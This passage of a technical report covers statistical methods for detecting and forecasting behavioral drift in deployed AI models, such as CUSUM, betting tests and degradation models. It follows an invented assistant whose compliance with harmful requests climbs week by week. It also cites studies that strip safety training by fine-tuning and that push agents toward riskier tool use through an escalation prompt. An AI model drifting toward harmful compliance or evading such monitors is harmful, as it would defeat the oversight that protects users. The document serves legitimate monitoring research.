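With a true rate of 1.0%, this CUSUM has an average run length of roughly 740 weeks. It raises about half as many false alarms as the three-sigma chart and still signals drift a week earlier on the expected path. Lorden gave the theoretical reason in 1971, when he proved that CUSUM comes close to the shortest possible worst-case delay when false alarms are rare. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, describes this as the first optimality result for the problem. Later work made the result exact. But the theorem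 assumes that the process jumps from one known distribution to another, while the company's rate climbs gradually, and the first two weeks of drift add nothing to the sum.

The company also has to know the metric's average before the drift. Its baseline is a single week's count of 20, and the true average could easily be 24. If so, CUSUM would raise a false alarm about every 20 weeks instead of every 14 years. A baseline of several weeks, or one much larger baseline test, would be worth the extra testing.

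Baselines are harder to set for data richer than counts. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) argues that classical alarm levels are impractical for the free text that generative AI takes in and produces, because they require a known or simple distribution before the change. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that a rule developed on one model can fail on another. Its CUSUM, developed on GPT-4o-mini, detected only 6 of 18 drifting dialogues on Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 on Gemma 3 12B. Ordinary dialogues also had no stable period to serve as a baseline, because quality began to decline at the first turn.

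### Bayesian change-point detection

CUSUM produces an alarm or silence. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, instead compute a probability for every possible date of the last change. Their method tracks the run length, which here means the time since the last change (not the time to a false alarm). Each week it does the following:

1. For each possible run length $r$, compute $\pi^{(r)}$, the probability of the new count given only the data in that run.
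2. Multiply by the previous probability of that run length and by $1 - H$, where $H$ is the hazard, the chance that the run ends now. The result is the weight for a run that continues, with length $r + 1$.
3. Multiply the same quantities by $H$ instead and add them up over all run lengths. The result is the weight for a new run, with length zero.
4. Divide all the weights by their total so that they sum to one.
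5. Add the new count to the data of each continuing run.

In symbols, with $x_{1:t}$ for all the data up to week $t$, the weights are

$$P(r_t = r_{t-1}+1,\, x_{1:t}) = P(r_{t-1},\, x_{1:t-1})\,\pi^{(r)}(1-H)$$

$$P(r_t = 0,\, x_{1:t}) = \sum_{r_{t-1}} P(r_{t-1},\, x_{1:t-1})\,\pi^{(r)}H$$

Suppose the company updates its assistant about every ten weeks, so that $H$ is 0.1, and treats any count from 10 to 59 as equally likely after an update. The level has long been 20, and this week's count is 32. That count has a probability of 0.34% at the old level and 2% after a change. Weighting these by 0.9 and 0.1 gives a 40% chance that the level has changed. If the next count is also 32, the chance rises to about 92%, and most of that probability falls on a change just before the first high count.

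The probability of a change depends strongly on the hazard. If a change is expected only once in 1,000 weeks, that probability would be less than 1% after the first count of 32. A company that knows its release dates could raise the hazard in those weeks, a small extension of the published method.

Adams and MacKay tried the method on measurements from a drilled well, stock returns, and British coal-mining disasters from 1851 to 1962. The coal data most resemble weekly compliance counts, because they are weekly counts of rare events, modeled as Poisson. None of the three tests involved AI systems. The method also assumes that the process is constant between abrupt changes, so it would approximate the company's steady climb as a series of steps. Fitting a sloping line within each run, instead of a constant level, would fix that, but the method would then need more data to recognize each run.

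### Why repeated looks break ordinary tests

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive each time it is run. If a monitor runs the test every week on independent data and acts on any significant result, it has a 93% chance of acting on at least one false positive within a year. The risk grows more slowly when the tests reuse overlapping data, but it still grows.

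*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured how often monitors raise false alarms on streams of 1,200 AI answers scored by an AI judge. At every fifth position, the monitor rescored a set of answers with fixed human labels to check whether the judge's scores had moved. A rolling significance test, repeated at every new score, raised false alarms on 75% of the streams without drift in one dataset and 67% in the other. A method designed for repeated testing raised false alarms on 3%.

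The fixed set also helps with the problem, described in the previous section, that a change in the judge can look like a change in the model. The product can't affect answers chosen before monitoring began, so if their scores move, the judge has changed. When Li gave the judge a stricter scoring prompt, the monitor correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and in every run on the other. This required frequent rescoring. When the set had 50 answers instead of 200 and was rescored a quarter as often, the monitor wrongly attributed an artificial change in the judge to the product in 48 of 60 runs.

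### Betting against the baseline

Li's reliable method is an e-process, which works like a series of bets. A bettor starts with $1 and bets each week that the assistant's rate has risen. If the rate is still 1.0%, the odds are fair, so no strategy makes money on average. If the $1 grows to a large sum anyway, the rate has probably changed.

For the company, the stake could multiply each week by the probability ratio behind CUSUM. A count of 30 multiplies the money by 8.7, while a count of 20 leaves 15 cents on the dollar. A theorem called Ville's inequality then guarantees that

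$$P(\text{wealth ever reaches } 1/\alpha) \le \alpha$$

when nothing has changed. An alarm at $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever sounding falsely, however long the monitoring lasts and however often anyone looks. CUSUM offers no such promise, because if it runs long enough without drift, it will eventually sound.

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) uses betting to audit a model through its API. The test sends the same prompts to the original model and the current one and scores both sets of answers for some behavior, such as toxicity. A small neural network, trained only on earlier prompts, chooses the next bet. A tolerance setting makes the bets less favorable, so that small, acceptable changes don't produce large winnings.

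In the main experiment, the researchers removed the safety training from three open models by fine-tuning and saved ten versions of each along the way. For Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original in almost 80% of trials within 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts for versions further from it. When the model had not changed, the false alarm rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts. The test needed only about 100 prompts to distinguish Llama 3's translations from those of a much better translation model.

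These numbers fit within one of the company's weekly tests, but they probably overstate how well the method would work for the company's purpose. Toxicity scores vary along a scale, so every answer carries some information, whereas most answers carry very little when a model refuses 98 or 99 requests in 100. The method also needs continued access to the original model or its stored answers, and it isn't designed to find isolated changes such as hidden backdoors.

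### Conformal martingales

The bets so far depend on knowing the baseline rate. A conformal martingale uses a set of reference scores instead. Each new score gets a p-value, which is roughly the share of reference scores at least as extreme as it is. If the new scores come from the same source as the reference scores, in no particular order, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a bettor can bet that too many will be small.

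Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, applies this to the scores of classifiers that flag harmful prompts. The update rule is

$$\log W_t = \log W_{t-1} + \log\kappa + (\kappa-1)\log p_t$$

where $W_t$ is the wealth, $p_t$ the p-value and $\kappa = 0.3$. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by about 7.5, a p-value of 0.5 halves it, and the break-even point is about 0.18. The detector keeps 50 of these bets running with different starting times, so that an old losing streak doesn't drown a recent change.

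On streams without a change, this detector's false-alarm rate was at most 1% for all four classifiers tested, but these streams reused the reference scores. The theoretical guarantee covers only 50 prompts at a time and depends on an assumption that Leong doesn't prove. A guarantee for the whole period would need a stricter alarm level. It would also stop holding if ordinary traffic changed for harmless reasons, since new scores would no longer resemble the reference set.

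### What the guarantee costs

A lifetime guarantee can delay the alarm by weeks. On the company's expected path, the simple bettor who starts in week 0 reaches $20 in week 6, the same week CUSUM raises its alarm. If monitoring had begun ten weeks earlier, while the rate was still 1.0%, ten straight losing bets would have reduced the bettor's dollar to less than a millionth of a cent. The bettor then wouldn't reach $20 until week 10, four weeks later, a delay as long as the company's entire repair.

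A better bettor stakes less when nothing is happening and so loses less. Another solution is to keep starting new bettors. *E-detectors* (2022) combines e-processes in this way, including in a version of CUSUM, and guarantees an average run length of at least $1/\alpha$ instead of limiting false alarms over a lifetime. The company would then need a much smaller $\alpha$, because 5% would guarantee an average of only 20 weeks before a false alarm.

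Experiments differ on how much delay to expect. Leong compared a betting test with a sliding-window detector on the same 120 streams of classifier scores. With equal reference data, the betting test took an average of 35.7 prompts to detect an abrupt change, and the sliding-window detector took 27.5. In a test with synthetic scores, where a fifth of the traffic changed over 50 prompts, the conformal detector detected the change in 13% of streams for one classifier, Llama Guard, compared with 97% for the sliding-window detector.

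In Li's tests, the e-process detected changes faster than a CUSUM-like detector calibrated on separate drift-free streams. On the first dataset, it detected an artificial change in the judge after 120 scored items, compared with 295 for the other detector. On the second, it took 140 items, compared with 165. It also detected a real switch to a newer judge model in 97% of runs on the first dataset, compared with 8% for the other detector. A betting test can therefore be faster than a conventional detector with controlled false alarms, though much depends on how well each is tuned to the change that occurs.

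### Detection on live traffic

The weekly test is an easy case because each request starts a new conversation and the company controls the mix of requests. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026), a review without new experiments, explains that live use is harder because successive interactions aren't independent: users respond to earlier answers, retrieved documents change, and tools feed results back to the model. Xie recommends reducing each interaction to a score for the property of interest and watching for a change in that score given the interactions before it.

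In Leong's main experiment, each of 800 runs fed a classifier 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, most of them harmful. The monitor compared the classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with an early reference window, using the largest gap between their cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov, or KS, statistic). It raised an alarm in every run, but 106 runs didn't count as valid detections because the monitor raised an alarm before the change or also raised one on a matching stream with no change. The other 86.8% were valid. With a window of 100, the average detection delay was 39.7 prompts. False-alarm rates ranged from 2% to 9.5%, depending on the classifier.

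Detection was fast in this case, but the change was abrupt and total, more like a bad update than slow drift. Gradual changes took longer to detect. A shift spread over 50 prompts took 94 prompts to detect, and one spread over 200 took 210.

Detection was slower still when only a small share of prompts changed. In a simulation where 12% of the scores came from the new source, CUSUM took 88 prompts to detect the change. The KS monitor took 1,421 and detected it in only 55% of streams. At 4%, CUSUM needed 931 prompts. These delays are optimistic because the scores came from a fitted distribution rather than a real classifier, and CUSUM started at the moment of the change.

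The KS monitor's false-alarm rate also rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when Leong added code, creative writing and longer conversations to the harmless prompts. Recalibrating on a representative sample lowered it to 2.6%. CUSUM gave false alarms on every stream in one run of the experiment but showed almost no increase in another, and Leong couldn't reconcile the two results. CUSUM's advantage in detecting small, persistent changes is therefore well supported by theory and simulation, but not yet by tests on mixed traffic.

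### From alarm to forecast

An alarm comes with an estimate of when the change began. For CUSUM, the standard estimate is the last time the statistic was at zero. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses this rule to locate where the hostile part of a prompt starts. On the company's expected path, the rule gives week 2. Drift began right after week 0, but the first counts were too low to keep the statistic above zero. The Bayesian method gives a range of dates with probabilities, which better reflects the uncertainty when the onset is this unclear.

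The onset of drift determines which data to fit. If an update in week 4 caused the whole rise from 1.0% to 2.0%, a line through all eleven weekly results would slope upward and reach 3.0% around week 16, but a line through only the results since week 4 would be flat and never reach 3.0%. Older results still help establish the baseline, but the monitor shouldn't use them to estimate the slope after a change.

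CUSUM would also raise an alarm in this case, in week 4 itself, but a monitor could not tell from the alarm alone whether the change was a step or a steady climb. The height of the statistic does not measure how fast the rate is rising either, since one week with 42 compliances brings it to 17.3, and so do a few weeks of moderately high counts.

The data around an alarm also make the drift look larger than it is, because the alarm sounds when the counts are high, and some are high by luck. If the alarm sounds $n$ weeks after the CUSUM was last at zero, the average weekly count since then must be above $24.7 + 12/n$. For three weeks, the average must be above 28.7, a rate of more than 1.4%, even if the true rate never moved from 1.0%.

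Fitting a trend to the count that triggered the alarm can make the forecast crossing much too early. Suppose the three-sigma chart raises an alarm in week 6, when the true average is 32. The alarm requires a count of 34 or more, and such counts average about 38. A line from 20 in week 0 to 38 in week 6 rises by 3 compliances a week instead of the true 2, so it reaches the threshold around week 13 instead of week 20.

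Results that arrive after the alarm don't have this bias, because they didn't help trigger it. A slope estimated from four weekly counts alone would have a standard error of about 2.7 compliances a week, which is larger than the slope itself. If the rise has been steady since week 0, estimating the slope by comparing the average of those counts with the baseline reduces the error to about 0.6. After an alarm in week 6, the company would have the four results by week 10, six weeks before the latest it could start a repair and have it ready by the crossing.

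## How is a measured trend turned into a forecast crossing time?

After an alarm, a forecaster has a series of weekly results, a rough idea of when the drift began, and a threshold that the metric hasn't reached yet. To forecast the crossing time, they also need a model of how the metric will move. Engineers built such models for things that wear out and call them degradation models. They mostly use two families. In a general path model, the true metric follows a smooth curve and all the scatter around it is measurement error. In a stochastic process model, the true metric moves partly at random. Both can fit the same eleven weekly results and still give different chances of a crossing next month.

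### Fitting a curve and extending it

Clark, Min and colleagues (2025), in *What Quality Engineers Need to Know about Degradation Models*, write the general path model as

$$y(t) = D(t) + \varepsilon(t)$$

where $y(t)$ is the measurement, $D(t)$ the true path and $\varepsilon(t)$ the error. The analyst picks a shape for the path, such as a straight line, and lets some of its parameters vary from one unit to the next. One of their examples follows 15 lasers used in telecommunications. An aging laser needs more current to give the same light, and it counts as failed once the current has risen by 10%. The lasers' lines have different slopes, so they reach the threshold at different times.

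Early studies extended each unit's line to the threshold and then treated the resulting dates as if they were observed failures, which ignores the error in each line. According to Clark and colleagues, Lu and Meeker were among the first to model the repeated measurements themselves, in 1993. Lu (1992), in *The use of degredation measures in assessing reliability*, a dissertation that Meeker supervised, had already used computer simulation to get from a fitted path to a distribution of crossing times. The procedure is simple:

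1. Fit the curve, and estimate how much its parameters vary or how uncertain they are.
2. Draw one set of parameters at random from that distribution.
3. Work out when the resulting curve reaches the threshold.
4. Repeat thousands of times. The share of curves that cross by a given date is the probability of crossing by then.

These methods don't require any observed crossings. *A comparison of degradation and failure-time analysis methods* (Lu, Meeker and Escobar, 1996) compared using repeated measurements of degradation with the older approach of recording only when units fail. Except in extreme cases, the repeated measurements gave more precise estimates, despite their measurement error. This is a mathematical result for a simple engineering model, but it is encouraging for AI developers, who will rarely have many past crossings to learn from.

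The invented company has one assistant, not 15 lasers, so it has no spread of slopes between units. The variation in step 2 therefore represents the company's uncertainty about a single slope.

### When the path itself wanders

A compliance rate may really go up and down from week to week, for instance because a routing fault affects more requests in some weeks than in others. The Wiener process is the standard model for this. Each week the true rate rises by $\mu$ on average, plus or minus a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$, the volatility. Over $t$ weeks the average rise is $\mu t$, while the random part has a standard deviation of only $\sigma\sqrt{t}$, because ups and downs partly cancel. (Statisticians call $\mu$ the drift, a narrower meaning than the word has elsewhere in this subject.)

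The gamma process and the inverse Gaussian process are also common choices, but they allow only upward movements. Chen and Li (2026), in *Modeling dependent degradation data considering inherent causal relationships for reliability analysis*, note that both need strictly monotonic data, whereas a Wiener process can describe data that fluctuate. Lee and Whitmore also list the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which tends to return to a fixed level.

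| Model | Can the true rate fall? | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| General path with a rising curve | No, though measurements can | A steady cause, such as weekly retraining on similar data |
| Wiener process | Yes | A trend with real ups and downs |
| Gamma or inverse Gaussian process | No | A running total, such as incidents since launch |
| Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process | Yes, and it is pulled back to one level | A rate that has settled after an update |

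For a behavioral rate, the choice is usually between a general path model and a Wiener process, which is a type of stochastic process model. Clark and colleagues recommend general path models in most cases because explanatory variables are easy to add and commercial software supports them, but warn that the confidence bands can be too narrow when the scatter is large. Stochastic process models capture that uncertainty better but can give biased results if the assumed trend is wrong.

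Their advice comes from work on coatings, metals and roads, where physics often suggests the shape of the curve. Nothing comparable suggests a shape for a compliance rate, so the advice is weaker here. It seems safer to run both models and check how far apart their forecasts are.

### The crossing-time formula

The Wiener process has the advantage of giving exact formulas for the mean and variance of the crossing time. If the current rate is a distance $d$ from the threshold and moves toward it at an average speed of $\mu$, the mean crossing time is $d/\mu$ weeks. Over that time, random movements add a variance of $\sigma^2 d/\mu$ to the rate. Dividing by $\mu^2$ converts this from squared percentage points to squared weeks, so the variance of the crossing time is $d\sigma^2/\mu^3$.

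The full distribution is the inverse Gaussian distribution. (The inverse Gaussian process in the table has a similar name but is a model of the path, not of the crossing time.) With $T$ counted in weeks from now,

$$P(T \le t) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu t - d}{\sigma\sqrt{t}}\right) + e^{2\mu d/\sigma^2}\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu t + d}{\sigma\sqrt{t}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Singpurwalla (2006), in *On competing risk and degradation processes*, gives this version for a rising process, although the paper misprints the variance. Lee and Whitmore give the mirror image, for a patient's health falling to zero.

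The first term is the chance that the true rate is at or above the threshold in week $t$. The second is the chance that the rate crossed the threshold earlier and has since fallen back below it. If $\mu$ were zero, the two terms would be equal, because a rate that has just reached the threshold is as likely to be below it later as above it. The exponential factor corrects for the upward trend.

In week 10 the invented assistant is at 2.0%, so $d$ is 1.0 percentage point. The drift $\mu$ is 0.1 points a week, and suppose $\sigma$ is 0.15. The mean time to crossing is then 10 weeks, with a variance of 22.5 and a standard deviation of about 4.7 weeks.

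| Weeks from now | Above 3.0% at that point | Crossed and came back | Total chance of a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3% | 1.1% | 3% |
| 5 | 6.8% | 2.8% | 10% |
| 6 | 13.8% | 4.8% | 19% |
| 10 | 50.0% | 9.0% | 59% |
| 20 | 93.2% | 2.8% | 96% |

The median crossing time is about nine weeks, slightly below the mean because a few slow paths take very long. A repair takes four weeks. If the company starts it now, there is a 3% chance that the true rate will cross the threshold before the repair is ready. If the company waits two weeks to start, the chance rises to 19%. Whether either chance is worth acting on depends on costs.

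### When the trend is flat or falling

The formula for the mean crossing time has $\mu$ in the denominator, so a small slope produces a very large mean. At 0.01 points a week, the mean is 100 weeks and the standard deviation is 150 weeks, so the forecast is of little use for planning a repair.

Under the model, a rate with a slope of exactly zero will still cross the threshold eventually through random variation alone. Half of all such paths would cross within about 98 weeks, but some of the others take so long that the mean crossing time is infinite, as Singpurwalla notes.

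With a falling trend, the rate may never cross. The chance that it ever does is

$$P(T < \infty) = e^{-2|\mu|d/\sigma^2}$$

For the assistant, the chance of ever crossing the threshold is 41% with a slope of −0.01 points a week and about 1% with a slope of −0.05. A forecaster who can't rule out a flat or falling trend should therefore give the chance of a crossing within a stated period, which is always defined, instead of a mean crossing time. With a zero slope, for example, that chance is 0.1% over the next four weeks and about 36% over the next year.

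### How well the slope is known

The company can only estimate the slope from eleven noisy tests, although the calculation so far has treated it as exactly 0.1 points a week. The standard error of a fitted slope is the error of a single test divided by the square root of the summed squared distances of the test dates from their average. A single test has an error of about 0.27 points at the average rate of 1.5%, and the squared distances for weeks 0 to 10 add up to 110. The standard error of the slope is therefore $0.27/\sqrt{110}$, or about 0.026 points a week.

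A 95% range for the slope therefore runs from about 0.05 to 0.15. At those rates, the metric would take between 7 and 20 weeks to cover the remaining 1.0 point. The uncertainty is lopsided because the time to crossing is the remaining distance divided by the slope. A slope 0.05 higher than estimated brings the crossing forward by about three weeks, while a slope 0.05 lower delays it by ten.

This range still assumes that the current rate is exactly 2.0%. A fitted line pivots around the middle of the data, so if its slope is too steep, its value in week 10 is probably too high as well. Allowing for errors in both the slope and the current rate widens the range to about 5 to 26 weeks.

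These estimates assume that the true rate follows a straight line. If it also varies randomly with a volatility of 0.15, some of the rise over the first ten weeks may have been random variation rather than trend, and the standard error of the slope grows to about 0.056. The 95% range for the slope then runs from slightly below zero to 0.21. Only more weeks of data would narrow this range much. More requests per test would barely help, because even perfect measurements would leave a standard error of nearly 0.05.

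Averaging the crossing formula over this wider range raises the chance of a crossing within four weeks from 3% to about 7%, and the chance that the assistant still hasn't crossed after 20 weeks from 4% to about 18%. A forecaster who uses only the best estimate of the slope will therefore underestimate the chance of both early and late crossings.

### Telling real movement from test noise

The volatility of 0.15 was an assumption. A real company would have to estimate it, and the obvious way of doing so goes badly wrong. The obvious way is to look at how much the measured rate jumps from week to week. But those jumps contain the random errors of two tests as well as any real movement:

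$$\text{variance of a weekly change} = \sigma^2 + 2\,SE^2$$

For the assistant, real movement contributes about 0.02 to the variance of the measured changes, and test errors contribute about 0.15, nearly nine tenths of the total. An analyst who attributed all the variance to real movement would estimate a volatility of about 0.41 and put the chance of a crossing within four weeks at 38% instead of 3%.

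The two sources leave different traces. A lucky or unlucky test affects one result, so a high reading tends to precede a fall. Real movement stays in the series, and later results start from the new level. Chen and Li use a model that includes both, along with uncertainty about the starting level and the slope:

$$Y(t) = Y_0 + a\,\Psi(t) + \sigma B(t) + \varepsilon$$

Here $a$ is the random slope, $\Psi(t)$ sets the shape of the trend, $B(t)$ is a standard Wiener process and $\varepsilon$ is the measurement error. They fit the model by maximum likelihood to records from many simulated aircraft engines. Eleven results from one assistant are too few to estimate all those quantities well. The company can make estimation easier by fixing the size of $\varepsilon$ beforehand, either from the sampling formula or from a repeated test like Kaplan's.

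### The first measured crossing usually comes early

The formula gives the time when the true rate crosses the threshold, but the formal trigger depends on noisy weekly tests, and each test is another chance for a high reading to set it off early. If the true rate rises linearly and reaches 3.0% in week 20, there is a 78% probability that at least one test reaches the threshold before then, and the median trigger date is week 18.

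So two forecasts that differ by two weeks can both be right, if one is about harm to users and the other is about when the company's rule will require it to act. A forecaster can simulate the trigger date by drawing a path for the true rate, adding test error to each weekly value, and recording the first week at or above 3.0%. A grader that misses some compliance delays the trigger instead, as an earlier section showed, and the delay can easily exceed two weeks.

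Weekly tests also don't show exactly when a rate crossed its threshold. When a measurement shows that a process has crossed since the last one, Lee and Whitmore treat the crossing time as interval-censored, meaning that it is known only to fall between the two measurements. Weekly tests can miss a crossing entirely if a fluctuating rate crosses the threshold and falls back below it before the next test. The formula still counts these brief crossings.

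### Percentages or odds?

A straight line in percentage points has an obvious defect. Extended far enough, it goes below 0% or above 100%, and a Wiener process starting at 1% can go negative within weeks. The usual remedy is to model the log-odds, or logit, of the rate:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Log-odds can take any value, and at low rates they are almost the same as the logarithm of the rate, so equal steps in log-odds mean nearly equal percentage growth in the rate. For rare behavior, this is often more plausible than growth by a fixed number of percentage points. For example, a change that makes every borderline request 10% more likely to succeed adds 0.1 percentage points when the rate is 1% and 0.3 percentage points when it is 3%.

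Studies of AI systems already use this scale to compare models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fitted a log-odds model to 29,923 results from 54 models on nine benchmarks to explain why rankings differ, but it made no forecasts.

The choice of scale changes the forecast, even though the threshold marks the same event on both scales. On the logit scale, the assistant's metric rose from −4.60 to −3.89 in ten weeks, and the threshold is at −3.48. At that pace, it would cross in about six more weeks, around week 16 instead of week 20. A four-week repair would then have to start by week 12 instead of week 16.

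The data can't say which is right. Halfway through, the straight line implies a rate of 1.5% and the logit curve about 1.4%, a difference of less than 0.1 points in a test with an error of 0.27. The logit scale is the better default, but the company should know that this choice, which looks like a technicality, is worth as much time as its entire repair. (Constant growth on the logit scale is a mild form of accelerating drift, which needs a treatment of its own.)

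The time scale on the horizontal axis also needs checking. Lee and Whitmore distinguish calendar time from running time, which measures whatever drives the change, such as a car's mileage or a worker's exposure to diesel exhaust. If the assistant's rate rises because of weekly retraining, the natural time scale is the number of retraining rounds. A three-week pause in retraining would then delay the crossing by about three weeks, but a forecast in calendar weeks would not account for the delay.

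### Updating the forecast each week

When a new result arrives, the forecaster re-estimates the path and asks for the chance of crossing in the next $s$ weeks, given that the metric has not crossed by now:

$$P(T \le t_0 + s \mid T > t_0,\ \text{data up to } t_0)$$

Engineers call the time left before failure the remaining useful life. Clark and colleagues compute it for a coating specimen that had not failed by time 150 in a laboratory test. They draw thousands of parameter values that are plausible given the measurements so far, then average the conditional probability of failure over those values.

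One surprising week should not move the forecast much. If the assistant complies with 46 requests in week 11 (2.3%) instead of the predicted 42, refitting the straight line raises the slope only from 0.100 to 0.108 and moves the crossing from week 20 to about week 19. If it complies with 38, the crossing moves to about week 21. If one ordinary result shifts the forecast by a month, the forecasting method is probably too sensitive to test noise.

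Other series can help update the forecast. Lee and Whitmore describe marker processes, which move together with the quantity of interest and are easier to observe. Doctors, for example, have long used the count of one type of white blood cell to follow the progress of AIDS. In Kaplan's experiment, a model's answers without reasoning got worse well before its answers with reasoning did. A company could track both and use the early series to help forecast the late one, if it first checked that the two are related in its own model.

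### Borrowing from earlier versions

In the early weeks of drift, an assistant's own measurements give a poor estimate of its slope. Engineers handle the same problem by starting with an estimate based on similar units. *A Joint Chance-Constrained Stochastic Programming Approach* (2022), a study of power grid maintenance, gives every generator and transmission line the same normal prior for its starting level and slope, then revises the slope with each sensor reading. *A Sensor-Driven Optimization Framework for Asset Management in Energy Systems* (2025) does the same for hydroelectric generators and notes that the best updating frequency depends on the cost of the data.

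For a software company, the similar units are earlier versions of the assistant. Let $b$ be the slope estimated from the current version, with standard error $s$, and suppose that the slopes of earlier versions averaged $m$ with a standard deviation of $\tau$. The combined estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{b/s^2 + m/\tau^2}{1/s^2 + 1/\tau^2}$$

Suppose earlier versions drifted upward by an average of 0.04 points a week, with a standard deviation of 0.03. After five weekly tests, the current version's own slope has a standard error of about 0.077 and gets only 13% of the weight in the combined slope. After eleven tests, it gets 57%, and the combined slope is 0.074 points a week, compared with 0.1 for the current version alone. Using the combined slope moves the expected crossing from week 20 to between weeks 23 and 24.

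A hierarchical model estimates the average slope, the spread between versions and each version's slope together. Versions that never crossed the threshold, or that the company retired early, still contribute their slopes. *Degradation modeling applied to residual lifetime prediction using functional data analysis* (2011) likewise bases its prior on earlier units' records, both complete and incomplete. *Residual lifetime prediction for heterogeneous degradation data by Bayesian semi-parametric method* (2025) combines a new unit's readings with other units' records to estimate the new unit's remaining time to the threshold.

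AI researchers use the same idea, called partial pooling, to measure models at a single point in time. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) pools information across test questions, which gives steadier estimates than treating each question separately or treating them all as alike. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) finds that a hierarchical model dampens the noise from a task with few questions. Neither study pools rates of drift across successive versions of a model. That is harder because a company may have only three or four earlier versions, too few to know how much versions differ, and because the method assumes that the new version is comparable to the old ones. A new training signal, like the one behind the GPT-4o episode, can suddenly make that assumption false.

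### Crossing times in six open models

One experiment gives some idea of how alike AI models are in this respect. In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, Fernandez (2026) ran six open models as agents that repeatedly chose a tool to use. An escalation protocol in the system prompt induced drift. Each run had 50 baseline steps followed by 500 more, and Fernandez recorded the first step at which a deviation score passed 0.20. The score, defined in *From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026), combines how far the mix of tools has moved from the baseline, how risky the chosen tools are, and how far the agent's depth of delegation has changed, smoothed over recent steps.

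| Model | Parameters | Mean crossing step (three runs) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 3.2 billion | 151 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 4 | 4.0 billion | 264 | 5.2 |
| Mistral | 7.2 billion | 157 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7.6 billion | 154 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.0 billion | 160 | 0.8 |
| gpt-oss | 20 billion | No crossing in 500 steps | |

Runs of the same model crossed at almost the same step, with a spread of 2% or less. But the experiment pushed every run in the same way on the same schedule, and real drift has no such schedule, so crossing times in deployment may vary more. The true spread is also larger than the table suggests. When Fernandez ran Llama 3.2 again at the same setting for another part of the study, it crossed at step 155, four steps later than in the original runs, whose standard deviation was under one step. Rath's simulation, which used no real agents but included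 different workflows, had a much wider spread, with a median crossing at 73 interactions and the middle half between 52 and 114.

Models differ enough that forecasting one model's crossing time from those of others can produce large errors. Four of the models crossed between steps 151 and 160. A forecast for Gemma 4 based on those four would have been about step 156, more than 100 steps too early. A forecast for gpt-oss based on all five models that crossed would have been about step 177, but gpt-oss had not crossed by step 500, and its average score at the end was only 0.07. Fernandez can't tell whether gpt-oss resists this kind of pressure altogether, would have crossed later, or responds to the prompt differently.

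Fernandez concludes that size doesn't determine the crossing time, citing the largest model, which was the only one that never crossed. That alone would also fit a theory that larger models resist drift better. Gemma 4 is better evidence, because it was the second smallest model but crossed later than three larger ones. Fernandez also suggests that models in the same family cross at similar times, because a larger Mistral model had crossed at step 156 in earlier work. But Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models also crossed within a few steps of that.

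In further tests of three models, Fernandez varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, between 0.2 and 0.8. The average crossing moved by 51 steps for Gemma 4, from 239 to 290, but by only 2 steps for Llama 3.2 and 5 for Mistral. Fernandez did three runs per setting and calls the results exploratory.

The score measures tool choice rather than compliance with harmful requests, and steps in a prompted run aren't equivalent to weeks in deployment. Fernandez measured crossing times but didn't forecast them. The same runs could be used to test a forecast with little extra work, by hiding the scores after step 100, computing a distribution of crossing times from the scores up to that point, and checking where the actual crossing fell in it.

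## How far ahead can a crossing be forecast when drift is not steady?

The week-20 forecast for the invented assistant assumes that its compliance rate keeps rising by 0.1 percentage points a week. If the rate instead grows by a constant percentage, it doubles every ten weeks. The two curves are

$$D(t) = 1 + 0.1t \qquad \text{and} \qquad D(t) = 2^{t/10}$$

Both start at 1.0% and reach 2.0% in week 10. The exponential curve, like the log-odds curve in the previous section, then reaches 3.0% about four weeks sooner than the straight line. The gap depends on how far away the threshold is:

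| Threshold | Weeks from now, linear | Weeks from now, exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | 2 | 1.4 |
| 2.5% | 5 | 3.2 |
| 3.0% | 10 | 5.8 |
| 5.0% | 30 | 13.2 |

The forecasts agree to within a week only when the straight-line forecast puts the crossing three weeks away or less, and by then it is too late to start a repair.

### Can the weekly results settle the shape?

Over the first ten weeks, the two curves are too close together for any single test to separate them. An analyst who fits both shapes to all eleven results and keeps the better fit would choose correctly about 57% of the time. Being right nine times in ten would take nearly 100,000 requests a week instead of 2,000. Even in week 15, just before the exponential curve crosses the threshold, the wrong shape would fit better about three times in ten.

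With 2,000 requests a week, test noise is a larger problem than uncertainty about the shape of the drift, because the range around the linear forecast includes the exponential date. With 20,000 requests a week, the 95% range for a linear forecast narrows to weeks 18 to 23, which excludes the exponential crossing in week 16. But even then, the better-fitting shape would be the right one only about 72% of the time. The narrow range accounts only for sampling error and assumes the drift is linear, so a company that trusted it could start its repair too late.

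### Bends, jumps and ceilings

Drift can also speed up partway. Shao and Wang (2018), in *Boundary crossing probabilities for diffusions with piecewise linear drifts*, extend the Wiener model of the previous section to two phases. Below a level $\theta$, the metric rises at a constant average speed. Above it, the speed depends on the level:

$$\mu(x) = \begin{cases} b_1 & x \le \theta \\ a_2x + b_2 & x > \theta \end{cases}$$

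The two speeds match at $\theta$. If $a_2$ is positive, each further rise makes the next one faster. Shao and Wang derive the distribution of crossing times in a form that a computer can use to calculate probabilities.

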